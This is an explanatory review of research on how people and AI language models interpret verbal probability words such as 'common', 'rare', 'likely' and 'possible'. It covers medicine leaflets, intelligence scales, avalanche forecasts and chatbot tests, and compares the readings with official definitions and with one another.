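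Berry, Raynor and Knapp (2002), in *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, also found that words led to much higher estimates of risk than figures, in four studies with more than 750 people. Words also produced higher estimates in two online experiments, with 148 and 137 people, which Knapp, Gardner and colleagues reported in *Perceived risk of medicine side effects in users of a patient information website*. Frequencies such as "1 in 40" seemed to work better than percentages for some readers.

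*Words or numbers? Communicating risk of adverse effects in written consumer health information* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials, including two reported in *Communicating risk of medication side effects* (Berry, Knapp and Raynor, 2003). People told that a side effect was "common" estimated its likelihood, on average, 35 percentage points higher than people given the equivalent figure. The difference was 32 points for "very common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". In the trials that reported this, only 9 to 50% of the people who saw a figure repeated it correctly. Two British groups ran all ten trials, so the results partly depend on their methods and on how people in Britain use the words.

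The EMA recommends that leaflets give a word and a figure together, but this format has had mixed results. Figures seem to help when they are added to words, but adding a word to a figure seems to do harm. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment in which 96 people were given a scenario about joining a clinical trial and read a booklet with either the European words alone or the words and their ranges. Berry and Hochhauser, who ran the experiment, titled their paper "Verbal labels can triple perceived risk in clinical trials". In a trial with 339 people, reviewed by Yang and colleagues, estimates for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel were higher when a word accompanied the figure, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Changing "may affect" to "will affect" made no real difference.

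In *Perceived risk of tamoxifen side effects*, Knapp, Gardner and colleagues tested exact frequencies against frequency bands, both with and without probability words, on 134 users of a cancer charity's website. People shown exact frequencies gave more accurate estimates for two of the four side effects and for the overall chance of having any side effect.

People do better when they can see all five words and have to choose one. Cheung, Wee and Thumboo (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, asked patients which European word described a given frequency. For 1 in 5, 56% correctly chose "very common", and for 1 in 40, 49% correctly chose "common". But for 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose the correct "uncommon", and for 1 in 4,000, more chose "uncommon" than the correct "rare". The most popular answer was never more than one grade off. Patients apparently understand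 the order of the words fairly well, but someone who reads about a single side effect has no list to compare it with.

A survey of 1,003 adults in England suggests that people interpret "very common" and "common" similarly. Asked about mild side effects, 84.4% thought "very common" meant more than 1 in 10 people, which is correct, but 81.2% thought the same of "common". *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?* reports that about 52% of the same people thought a "very common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them, and 45% thought so of a "common" one. For each of "uncommon", "rare" and "very rare", the share was below 10%.

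### Effects on decisions

Overestimating the risk of side effects can make people less willing to take a medicine they need. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, people rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to take the medicine or keep taking it. Those who saw numbers instead of words scored 1.45 points higher when the side effect was "very common", 0.90 higher when it was "common" and 0.39 higher when it was "rare". They were also more satisfied with the information.

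These are stated intentions. Nearly all of the trials used imaginary scenarios and asked people immediately after they read the text, and nobody followed up to see what they took. Yang and colleagues similarly found that none of 27 studies of medicine information directly showed fewer medication errors, hospital admissions or deaths.

There is some evidence from outside these experiments that how risk is presented affects what people do. In 1995, British doctors and newspapers warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was only 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra case per 7,000 women, but many women stopped taking the pills, and many unwanted pregnancies followed. The warning used a number, so figures can mislead as badly as words when they leave out the starting risk.

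Wording may influence how people feel. In a placebo trial that Yang and colleagues describe, 54.5% of the people who read a standard side-effect warning blamed the inactive tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positively framed version. The trial did not compare words with numbers, but it suggests that patients who expect a "common" side effect may be more likely to notice one.

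### The 2021 review of lay readings

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on what medical risk words mean to people without medical training. It covers 33 studies published in English between 1967 and 2020, selected from 26,793 titles and abstracts found by searching seven databases and four journals. Twenty-four of the studies asked people to put numbers on words.

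The team pooled the results for words that at least three studies had covered in enough detail. They used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true average differs from study to study, as it might if one study surveyed students and another surveyed heart patients. Each study's weight is 1/(s² + τ²), where s is the standard error of its average and τ² is the variance between studies. When results differ a lot between studies, τ² is large, and a big study counts for only slightly more than a small one.

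| Word | Studies | Pooled lay reading | 95% confidence interval | Lowest and highest study averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 3 | 60.1% | 42.4–77.9% | 38.5% and 71.6% |
| Common | 6 | 58.7% | 50.4–67.1% | 34.2% and 70.5% |
| Uncommon | 4 | 17.6% | 13.2–22.1% | 13.3% and 22.9% |
| Rare | 7 | 10.0% | 8.0–12.0% | 7% and 21% |

The pooled reading of "common" is nearly six times the top of the European band, and the pooled reading of "rare" is 100 times the top of its band. The statin patients' average of 34.2% is far above the official definition of "common", yet it is the lowest average from any study of that word. Individual answers varied much more than the averages, from 10 to 100% for "common" and from 0 to 80% for "rare", so some people gave "rare" a higher probability than others gave "common".

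Severity made only a modest difference. People read "common" as 43.1% for a severe event and 50.5% for a mild one.

Andreadis and colleagues also report that 70.1% of people misinterpreted the European words, giving a number outside the official band. The figure comes from only two studies, and 1,003 of the 1,053 participants were in the English survey. The test is very strict for the rarer words, since someone who reads "rare" as 1% is counted as wrong, though few people naturally think in hundredths of a percent.

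In 10 of the 12 groups covered by the review, most people preferred to be given numbers, either alone or with words. The exceptions were a group of mothers asked about newborn care and a group of breast cancer patients, in which slim majorities preferred words. Doctors often don't give patients the numbers most of them want. In one survey cited in the review, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. However, many of the studies recorded little about their participants' education or skill with numbers, and other research has found that people who are less comfortable with numbers have a weaker preference for them.

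### Why the gap is larger than in intelligence

Lay readings of the intelligence words are much closer to the official bands. In the same review, the pooled reading of "likely" was 71.9%, which fits the US, UK, NATO and IPCC definitions. The pooled reading of "unlikely" was 17.7%, about two points below the US band and seven below the British one. The lay reading of "common", by contrast, is 49 points above the top of the European band.

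One cause is that the European words describe rates among many patients. A doctor with 300 patients on a drug will see a 2% side effect in about six of them and can reasonably call it common, but any one patient will almost certainly not get it.

The European side-effect bands are also concentrated at the low end of the probability range, with four of the five words covering chances below 10%. An intelligence scale has to cover everything from near-impossibility to near-certainty, so its words are spread out roughly as people use them. A side effect with a 3% chance is "common" on a leaflet, while a US intelligence analyst would say there was "almost no chance" of it.

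Misreadings can also be proportionally larger for low probabilities. A 55% chance can be overestimated by a factor of about 1.8 at most, because probabilities stop at 100%, but reading a 0.01% chance as 10% overestimates it a thousandfold. This matters most for serious side effects. Someone who would accept a drug only if the chance of pancreatitis were below 1% should accept one with a chance of 0.04%, but would refuse it if they read "rare" as 18%.

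*What do we know about communicating risk?*, a 2008 review, notes that such scales rest on an assumption that someone can fix the relationship between words and numbers from outside. The experiments are strong evidence against that assumption for patients who see only the word. Different words might help with the "common" band, since people already read "rare" as about 10%. A word for one chance in 5,000 is harder to find. Büchter and colleagues looked at an earlier study of the lowest-rated terms, in which participants took even "almost never" to mean 9.9%.

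## How people read probability words

Most studies of side-effect words asked people for one number per word. This is the quickest way to measure how lay people read a word, but it doesn't show which other numbers they would accept. Someone who answers 75% for "likely" might also accept 65%. Two people who answer 70% and 80% might accept each other's numbers, so single answers can make readers seem to disagree more than they do.

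Asking for a range partly solves this problem. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz used both methods and also asked which words suited each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The three methods gave highly consistent results. But a range has sharp cutoffs, and few people would say that "likely" fits 60% perfectly and 59% not at all.

### Membership functions

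In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) measured a curve, called a membership function, for each probability word. It shows how well the word describes each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

A reader's understanding of "likely" can be drawn as a curve showing how well the word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For one hypothetical reader, the curve might start to rise from 0 at 50%, pass 0.5 at 60%, peak at 1 at 75%, and fall to about 0.3 at 95%, where a stronger word would be better. A single number would give only the peak, and a range would give only the probabilities that the word fits reasonably well.

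In a follow-up study, *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) obtained such curves from 20 graduate students. The students saw a word above a spinner, a disc divided into red and yellow. They moved an arrow along a line to show how well the word described the chance of landing on yellow, without having to think in numbers.

In another task, the students saw two spinners and moved the arrow towards the one that the word described better. Each word had six probabilities, which made 15 pairs. For each probability in a pair, the researchers recorded the arrow's position as R, from 0 (the other probability fits far better) to 1 (this one fits far better), and converted it to 2R − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. They averaged this value over all of a probability's comparisons to get its height on the curve, then rescaled the curve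 so that its highest point was 1.

Each student's curves changed little between sessions a day or two apart, with an average correlation of 0.86, but curves differed greatly between students in both position and shape. Of the 40 curves for "likely" and "probable" (one from each method for each student), 20 peaked in the middle of the tested range and 17 rose all the way to 95%, the top of the range. For students with rising curves, "likely" includes near-certainty, as the IPCC's nested term does. For students with peaked curves, it works more like the US and British terms, which stop at 80% and 75%. An average of the two shapes would describe neither group, and Rapoport and colleagues considered averaging across people meaningless.

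The curves for "possible" varied the most in shape. Of the 40 curves, 22 had a peak, 6 rose, 3 fell and 9 were irregular. Students therefore disagreed about whether a 77% chance was a better example of "possible" than a 32% chance.

Adding "very" had a clearer effect. The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh had proposed that "very" raises each score on the curve to a power r, such as 2:

fit of "very likely" at p = (fit of "likely" at p)ʳ

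Adding "very" to a probability word can be modelled as squaring how well the word fits each probability. If "likely" fits a 60% chance to degree 0.5, "very likely" fits it to degree 0.25. This rule described seven of the ten students whose curves of fit against probability rose or fell steadily for the plain word. It fails for peaked curves, because squaring leaves the peak at the same probability, while most students thought "very likely" fit better and better up to 95%. "Rather" had no consistent effect, so "rather likely" may be stronger than "likely" to one reader and weaker to another.

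### Averages and individuals

Averages look much more orderly than individual curves. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared the average readings of 52 expressions in 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies used different questions, instructions and contexts, but their averages for most expressions varied only modestly. "Certain" averaged 95% and "impossible" 1%, whereas Kent's table puts certainty at 100% and impossibility at 0%.

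The main exception was again "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, gives its range as 17 to 89%, with an average of 42%.

Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves a word's distance from the nearest end of the scale. A negative form such as "unlikely" is about half as far from 0% as the positive form is from 100%. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points from 100%, so "very likely" should mean about 85% and "unlikely" about 15%.

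Surveys can produce nearly the same average even when the people in them disagree widely. If half the people in each of two surveys answered 20% and the other half 80%, both surveys would average 50%, although nobody gave that answer. Averages also become more stable as surveys grow, however much individuals differ. The standard error of an average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual answers and n is the number of people. If s is 20 percentage points and n is 100, the standard error is only 2 points, so repeated surveys would produce very similar averages even though two people picked at random would often differ by 20 points or more.

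### Kucharski's quiz

The largest open dataset on probability words comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. He reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than 5,000 people made over 150,000 judgements. They first compared pairs of phrases, then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, in random order and with no context.

Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated medians and percentiles for the 5,174 people in the published data. The table shows some of them beside the British bands. The "middle 80%" column excludes the lowest and highest tenths of the answers.

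| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | ≈95 to <100% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% | ≈80 to ≈90% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | ≈55 to ≈75% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% | ≈55 to ≈75% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | ≈40 to <50% |
| About even | 50% | 50% | – |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% | – |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | ≈25 to ≈35% |
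| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | ≈10 to ≈20% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% | >0 to ≈5% |

"Realistic possibility" varied more than any other phrase, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points, about twice that of "likely". Its mean was 57%, with a standard error of only 0.3 points, but a tenth of the participants put it at 25% or lower and a tenth at 80% or higher, so a precise average can hide wide disagreement. The British band for the phrase is below 50%, but the median answer was above 50%. If a British report called a government's fall "a realistic possibility" because the chance was 42%, a typical participant would think the government was more likely to fall than to survive.

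Participants' medians for "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" are below the British bands. The median for "highly unlikely" is 5%, which fits NATO's definition (below 10%) better than the British one. "Remote chance" has the same median, although the two phrases are separate grades on the British scale.

Some medians lie exactly on the edge of a band, partly because people like round numbers. More than half of the answers were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. A median of exactly 75% for "likely" therefore doesn't mean that typical readers put the word's upper limit where the British scale does.

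The quiz results follow the halving rule closely for "highly". The rule predicts 86.3% for "highly likely" from the mean of 72.6% for "likely", and the actual mean was 85.3%. It predicts 9.5% for "highly unlikely" from the mean of 19% for "unlikely", and the actual figure was 9.2%. The rule is less accurate for the negative form, predicting 13.7% for "unlikely" rather than 19%.

The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample. Of those who gave their country, 78% lived in the UK or the US. Of those who described their English, 84% spoke it as a first language. Thimons notes that the participants were highly educated and may often come across probability words at work. The general public could well disagree more than these participants did.

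### Base rate and severity

Readers take account of what they already know about an event when they interpret a probability word. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, tested this by varying the base rate, or how often such events normally happen. In one experiment, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical situations. In another, students read pairs of forecasts about similar events, one of which a separate group had judged more probable.

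In both experiments, a higher base rate led to much higher readings of neutral words like "possible" and above-neutral words like "usually". Readings of words like "rarely" changed much less. The students' readings looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 75% and gives that figure and the base rate equal weight, they will read "likely" as 40% for an event with a base rate of 5%, and as 65% for one with a base rate of 55%. This can cause errors even when the reader knows the correct base rate. A forecaster who calls a rare event "likely" has presumably already allowed for its rarity, so a reader who lowers the estimate for the same reason counts the rarity twice.

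Context can affect how people interpret even numerical forecasts. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, gave people experts' numbers and asked them to rate how certain an event seemed on scales without numbers. The ratings depended on the context. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe an experiment in which people put a numerical risk of catching malaria on a trip into words. Those who thought the trip was to Honolulu chose weaker phrases, such as "quite unlikely", than those who thought it was to Calcutta, and later remembered the number as lower.

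The severity of an event also affects how people read probability words. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what number a doctor had in mind when using the same phrase, such as "slight chance", for conditions including warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. The answers varied with how severe the condition was and how common people thought it was, but neither factor could explain some strong effects of context.

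Severe conditions are often rarer than mild ones, so the effects of severity and prevalence can be hard to separate. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), chose deafness and insomnia because they considered them about equally prevalent in France. They asked 810 French adults to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop each condition. The participants rated how well each probability from 10 to 100%, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought. On average, their ratings peaked at 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

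Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute the difference to politeness. People often say "possibly" to soften bad news they are fairly sure of. Sixty percent of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. The average peak for deafness was 74% among those who suspected tact and 55% among those who thought the doctor was unsure. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave them almost the same probability (56% and 57%). These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because participants answered the question about tact after giving their ratings and may have chosen an answer that justified those ratings.

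Politeness may also explain why severity had the opposite effect on "common" in the medical studies, where people gave slightly lower numbers for severe side effects. Readers are unlikely to see the word "common" in a leaflet as an attempt to soften the news, so they may rely more on their belief that severe side effects are rare.

### Negation, direction and language

People usually read negative words like "unlikely" as further from 50% than their positive counterparts, like "likely". Reagan and colleagues found this pattern except in expressions that used the word "chance". The quiz shows it too, with medians 25 points above 50% for "likely" and 30 points below for "unlikely".

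A symmetrical scale like the American one fits how people read "likely" better than how they read "unlikely". The middle 80% of quiz answers for "likely" ran from 60 to 85%, close to the US band of 55 to 80%. For "unlikely" they ran from 5 to 30%, while the US band runs from 20 to 45%. An analyst who follows the US scale and calls a 40% chance "unlikely" will lead most readers to expect a much lower one.

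Words with similar numerical meanings can also direct attention differently. "There is a small chance that the treatment will work" encourages people to think of reasons it might, while "it is doubtful that it will work" encourages them to think of reasons it might not. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun proposed that most probability phrases have a positive or negative direction, separate from their numerical meaning. *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten, 2003) reports two experiments that tested whether a phrase's curve predicts its direction. A curve concentrated at high probabilities would suggest a positive direction, but "a small chance" is positive despite its low number. Direction may also explain why "unlikely" and "a realistic possibility", the American and British terms for a 42%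 chance, suggest different attitudes to the risk.

Translation seems to matter less than context. Mosteller and Youtz reviewed studies of translation into other languages and found only mild effects. Differences between English-speaking countries also appear small. Kucharski estimated that, other things being equal, Americans in the quiz gave numbers only about 1.03 times as high as British participants. Only 40 people in the quiz said they were not fluent in English, so it provides little evidence about how such readers interpret English probability words.

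### Avalanche forecasters

European avalanche services use "possible" and "likely" to describe the chance of someone triggering an avalanche. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked Scotland's professional forecasters how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "likely". Ten of the 19 respondents answered 50 or fewer, including one who answered 8. All four official scales in the earlier comparison put "likely" above 50%.

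The wording of the question probably explains much of this. The researchers also surveyed forecast users and randomly gave each of them one of three versions of the question. When it was about 100 slopes, 54% of users put "likely" at 50% or less, almost the same share as among the forecasters. Only 18% did so when asked for a percentage chance, and 16% when asked how certain they were that an avalanche would occur. The forecasters saw only the version about slopes, so nobody knows how they would have answered the others.

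The low base rate may also have influenced the forecasters. The European danger scale describes triggering an avalanche as "likely" when the danger level is "high", but Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance at that level is no more than 10% per slope. By ordinary standards, 10% is "unlikely", yet a forecaster who used that word could encourage people to take a deadly risk. Ebert and colleagues suggest instead describing how easily a person could trigger an avalanche, or comparing the danger with that on other days.

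The forecasters all answered the same question about the same mountains, so neither the question nor the base rate explains why their answers differed so much. Their answers ranged from 2 to 50 for "possible" and from 28 to 90 for "very likely". One forecaster's "very likely" therefore meant a lower probability than another's "possible", although they work for the same service and write warnings for the same public.

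### Testing the idea of an ordinary meaning

If each word had an ordinary meaning, an institution could adopt it and would hardly need to explain its scale. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages might agree well enough to support a standard vocabulary. Rapoport and colleagues were more sceptical and warned that differences between individuals should concern anyone designing software that gives each word a single meaning.

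Both views are right about some words. At least 80% of the quiz participants put "about even" at exactly 50%, and at least 80% put "almost certain" between 90 and 99%. A band of 60 to 85% for "likely" would include at least 80% of the answers and be no wider than the US band. But a band for "realistic possibility" would have to run from 25 to 80% to include that many answers, which would give readers almost no information. "Possible" has a similar problem, so Kent had good reason to leave it off the scale.

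Even the agreement on "likely" comes from people reading the word without context. In the avalanche survey, users read "likely" as 59% on average across the three versions of the question, well below the quiz mean of 72.6%. The groups and questions differed, so context may not explain the whole gap, but the base-rate experiments suggest it explains some of it. A band taken from the quiz would therefore fit some topics better than others.

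The idea of an ordinary meaning also assumes that people use these words mainly to express a number. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, asked people which outcomes they associate with each word. Participants tended to link "possible" with the highest outcomes and "certain" with the lowest. For example, someone who expects a parcel to take between two and eight days might say that it will "certainly" take two days and could "possibly" take eight. Here "possibly" marks the top of a range, and the chance of an eight-day wait may be only 1 or 2%.

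Where an official band differs from the ordinary reading of a word, publishing the definition may not be enough to change how people use it. *Perception of Probability Words* describes a survey in which NATO officers put numbers on probability words. The officers knew Kent's scale, but their answers showed that they weren't using it.

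## What AI models take the words to mean

Language models learn probability words from text by people who disagree about what the words mean. Unless a developer or user gives the model a probability range for each word, it has no official definition, so researchers must infer what it takes the word to mean. Most ask the model for a number, as they would ask a person. Others have it choose between bets, or give it forecasts and see which word it picks. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead derived each word's value from how often a model's answers were right when it used the word, and the results differed from the values people give those words.

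### Two early tests of GPT-4

Two studies from 2024 reached apparently opposite conclusions about GPT-4. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought it was. An answer's score was the percentage of people who had chosen the same number for that expression. Someone who always gave the most popular number would have averaged 27.6 over the fourteen expressions. The average person scored 17.6, GPT-4 scored 24.4 and Google's Gemini scored 25.4. Seven of the ten models scored significantly better than the average person, because they usually gave a typical answer and many people didn't. All but two small models put the expressions in roughly the right order of probability.

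Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and Baidu's ERNIE-4.0, which was trained mainly on Chinese text. They put 17 phrases into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us", asked each model for the event's probability, and compared the answers with an earlier survey of 123 people. In the version published in npj Complexity, models and people differed significantly on 13 of the 17 phrases, according to Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from the researchers' university. GPT-4 often put "likely" near four-fifths, while people put it near two-thirds.

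In the 2024 version, GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely" and "little chance". The medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-3.5 generally matched people more closely than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 was the stronger model in most other respects.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a statistically significant difference can be small. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on "probable", but the medians were only 5 points apart, and two people picked at random would often differ by more than that. A model can therefore differ significantly from people as a group and still be closer to the typical reading than most people are.

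The questions also differed. Belem and her team asked what a speaker believed, while Tang and colleagues asked for the model's own estimate, which could depend on the event as well as the word. Several sentences in the Tang study describe things that usually happen, such as a museum getting crowded on weekends. The 123 people in the survey never saw these sentences, so GPT-4's reading of "likely" may be high partly because the events described are common.

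Belem and colleagues found that models' own beliefs can affect their answers about what someone else believes. In a second experiment, the speakers made claims that were clearly true or false, such as naming the right or wrong capital of a country. The six best models gave the same word a probability 7 points lower on average when the claim was false. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People changed their answers much less. The models seem to have confused what the speaker thought with what the models had learned in training, much as people mix a word's meaning with the base rate.

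### Newer models on eleven words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) is the most extensive test of newer models, covering 19 of them, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers showed each model eleven words with no speaker or event, and asked ten times for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the results with the human averages Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990.

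On average, the models put the words in the same order as people and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word. People disagree about it too, so the models may have learned the disagreement along with the word.

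The models gave higher numbers than people for most other words too. Adding the averages for two opposite words shows the difference. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact complements, such as 75% and 25%, they would add up to 100. The human averages add up to 85, because people place "unlikely" further from 50% than "likely". The models' averages add up to 95.7, which is 10.7 points higher, or about 5.4 points per word. The same calculation gives 3.6 points per word for "probable" and "improbable", but only 1.4 for "very likely" and "very unlikely".

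The increase was about 2.1 points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable". Together with the sums, this implies that the models were roughly 5.5 points above people on the negative words and 3.5 points above them on the positive ones. Petridis and colleagues call the 2.1-point difference suggestive because it was only borderline significant. Both increases are small compared with the disagreement among people in Kucharski's quiz.

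When asked to explain their answers, most models became more consistent from one attempt to the next but moved further apart from each other. Some small models lost track of the question. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" near zero, sometimes at 50% and once at 90%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often anyone would type such an oddly punctuated prompt. These answers are weak evidence of how the models understand the words, but a user who asked the same question would still get them.

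When they didn't have to explain "possible", several stronger models gave nearly the same number for it each time, which made the word look clearer than it is. Their answers became less consistent when they had to explain it. An earlier study, *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, directly asked GPT-4 and 25 people how ambiguous they found 23 phrases. The two sets of ratings rose together, but a 10-point rise in GPT-4's rating corresponded to a rise in the median human rating of only about 5 points in an investment context and 7 in a medical one. GPT-4 apparently treated the difference between clear and ambiguous phrases as larger than people did.

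A model's definition of a word may also differ from how it acts on the word. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) offered seven models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a choice between two lotteries with the same prize. One gave the chance of winning as a percentage and the other as a word. The word's value is the percentage at which a model picks each lottery half the time. For example, a model might pick the percentage lottery 40% of the time when it offers a 60% chance of winning, and 60% of the time when it offers a 70% chance. A straight line between these points puts the word at 65%.

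The models ranked the fourteen words in much the same order but gave them different values. The method would understate every word's value for a model that avoids vague odds, because that model would choose the percentage lottery too often. In a second set of lotteries, Wang and colleagues replaced the percentages with words that had closely matching values for each model, and the models' choices still changed. An AI agent may therefore decide differently after reading "likely" than after reading the percentage it gives as the word's meaning.

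### The choice of human benchmark

How far models are from people depends heavily on which people. The table compares two of the model results above with different human benchmarks.

| Model reading | Human benchmark | People's reading | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely", GPT-4: about 80% | Survey of 123 people | about 65% | +15 |
| | Kucharski's quiz (median) | 75% | +5 |
| | Experiment with 94 people | 80% | 0 |
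| "Possible", 19 models: about 51% | Mosteller and Youtz | 37% | +14 |
| | 2021 review of medical words | 43% | +8 |
| | Experiment with 94 people | 60% | −9 |

The figures for the 94 people come from the experiment by Belem's team, as Wang and colleagues list them. They are all multiples of five and are apparently the most common answers, while most of the other benchmarks are means or medians. This difference matters a lot for "possible". If most people answer 50 or 60% but a large minority answers 10%, the mean will be well below the most common answer. If a model gives the most common answer, its figure will then seem too high compared with the mean, although more people agree with that figure than with the mean.

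Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, writes that a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance while a human reader assumes about 65%. Those figures fairly describe GPT-4 and the survey of 123 people, but the headline's "chatbots" suggests a finding about chatbots in general. GPT-4 is an old model, and the survey's figure for "likely" is lower than the others in this comparison. In the medical study described next, four later chatbots read "likely" as 69% on average, compared with 72% for people.

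The benchmarks also vary in age, and Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the words differently now than when Mosteller and Youtz compiled their benchmark. The best comparison would come from asking models and people the same questions at the same time, as in the experiment with 94 people.

### Chatbots and medical words

In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in March 2025. They asked each chatbot 800 questions, worded as a patient might word them, about what ten probability words meant. They varied how serious the condition was and how anxious the patient sounded.

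The chatbots often gave no number. ChatGPT gave none 93.5% of the time, Gemini 93.0%, Grok 76.1% and Claude 30.9%. A serious condition multiplied the odds of getting no number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. At the second ratio, a chatbot that gave no number for half of the calm questions would give none for about 82% of the anxious ones. Anxious patients did get answers that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read, but most patients prefer numbers.

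In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues told the chatbots to always give a single number. The table shows some of the results for mild conditions and calm wording, next to laypeople's pooled interpretations from the 2021 review, which two of the same researchers worked on.

| Word | People | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6% and 6.0% |
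| Uncommon | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% and 15.0% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.0% and 20.5% |
| Possible | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8% and 55.5% |
| Common | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5% and 65.5% |
| Usual | 75.4% | 42.0% | 15.1% and 52.5% |
| Likely | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8% and 74.2% |
| Very likely | 84.3% | 82.2% | 77.0% and 90.0% |

The chatbots agreed closely with people, and with each other, on "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". They disagreed on words that describe how often something happens. Claude gave "common" a value of 16.5% and Gemini gave it 65.5%, so a patient who asked both about the same leaflet could get estimates that differed by a factor of four. The largest difference between chatbots and people was for "usual", which every chatbot rated much lower than people did.

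All four chatbots put "common" above 10%, the top of the European band for side effects. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' readings are closer to those of lay people than to the official definitions, and that chatbots could therefore make patients' misunderstandings worse. That conclusion fits Gemini and ChatGPT, but Claude's and Grok's figures for "common" (16.5% and 24.5%) are closer to the European band than to the lay reading. Patients who believed Claude or Grok would still overestimate the risk, but by less than if they relied on their own reading of the word.

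In 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word, the seriousness of the condition or the patient's anxious tone significantly changed the chatbot's interpretation. Neither should affect the answer when someone asks what a leaflet means by "rare", because the European definition is the same for a headache and a heart attack.

All four chatbots are now several generations old. The larger 2026 test doesn't show whether newer ones do better on these words, because its eleven words include "likely" and "possible" but not "common", "rare" or "usual".

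### Gendered wording and prompt language

Tang and colleagues also tested whether pronouns and the language of the prompt affect the models' answers. The pronoun test used ten sentences about a person's habits, such as waking up at 6 a.m., with "he" or "she" as the subject. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers varied less than they did for the gender-neutral sentences. For "highly unlikely", "improbable" and "highly likely", the models sometimes gave the same number for all ten sentences.

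The 2024 version of the study found no significant differences between "he" and "she", so it doesn't support Kejriwal's claim that estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she". Ballon instead says that any gendered pronoun made the answers more uniform, possibly because sentences about "he" or "she" tend to be formulaic in the training data.

A simpler explanation is the sentences' subject matter. In the 2024 version, the gendered sentences are all about one person's routine, while the neutral ones are about film festivals, restaurants, a military airfield and other unrelated subjects. Answers would probably vary less across ten similar sentences whatever the pronoun. To isolate the effect of gender, a test would have to use the same sentence with "he", "she" and "they".

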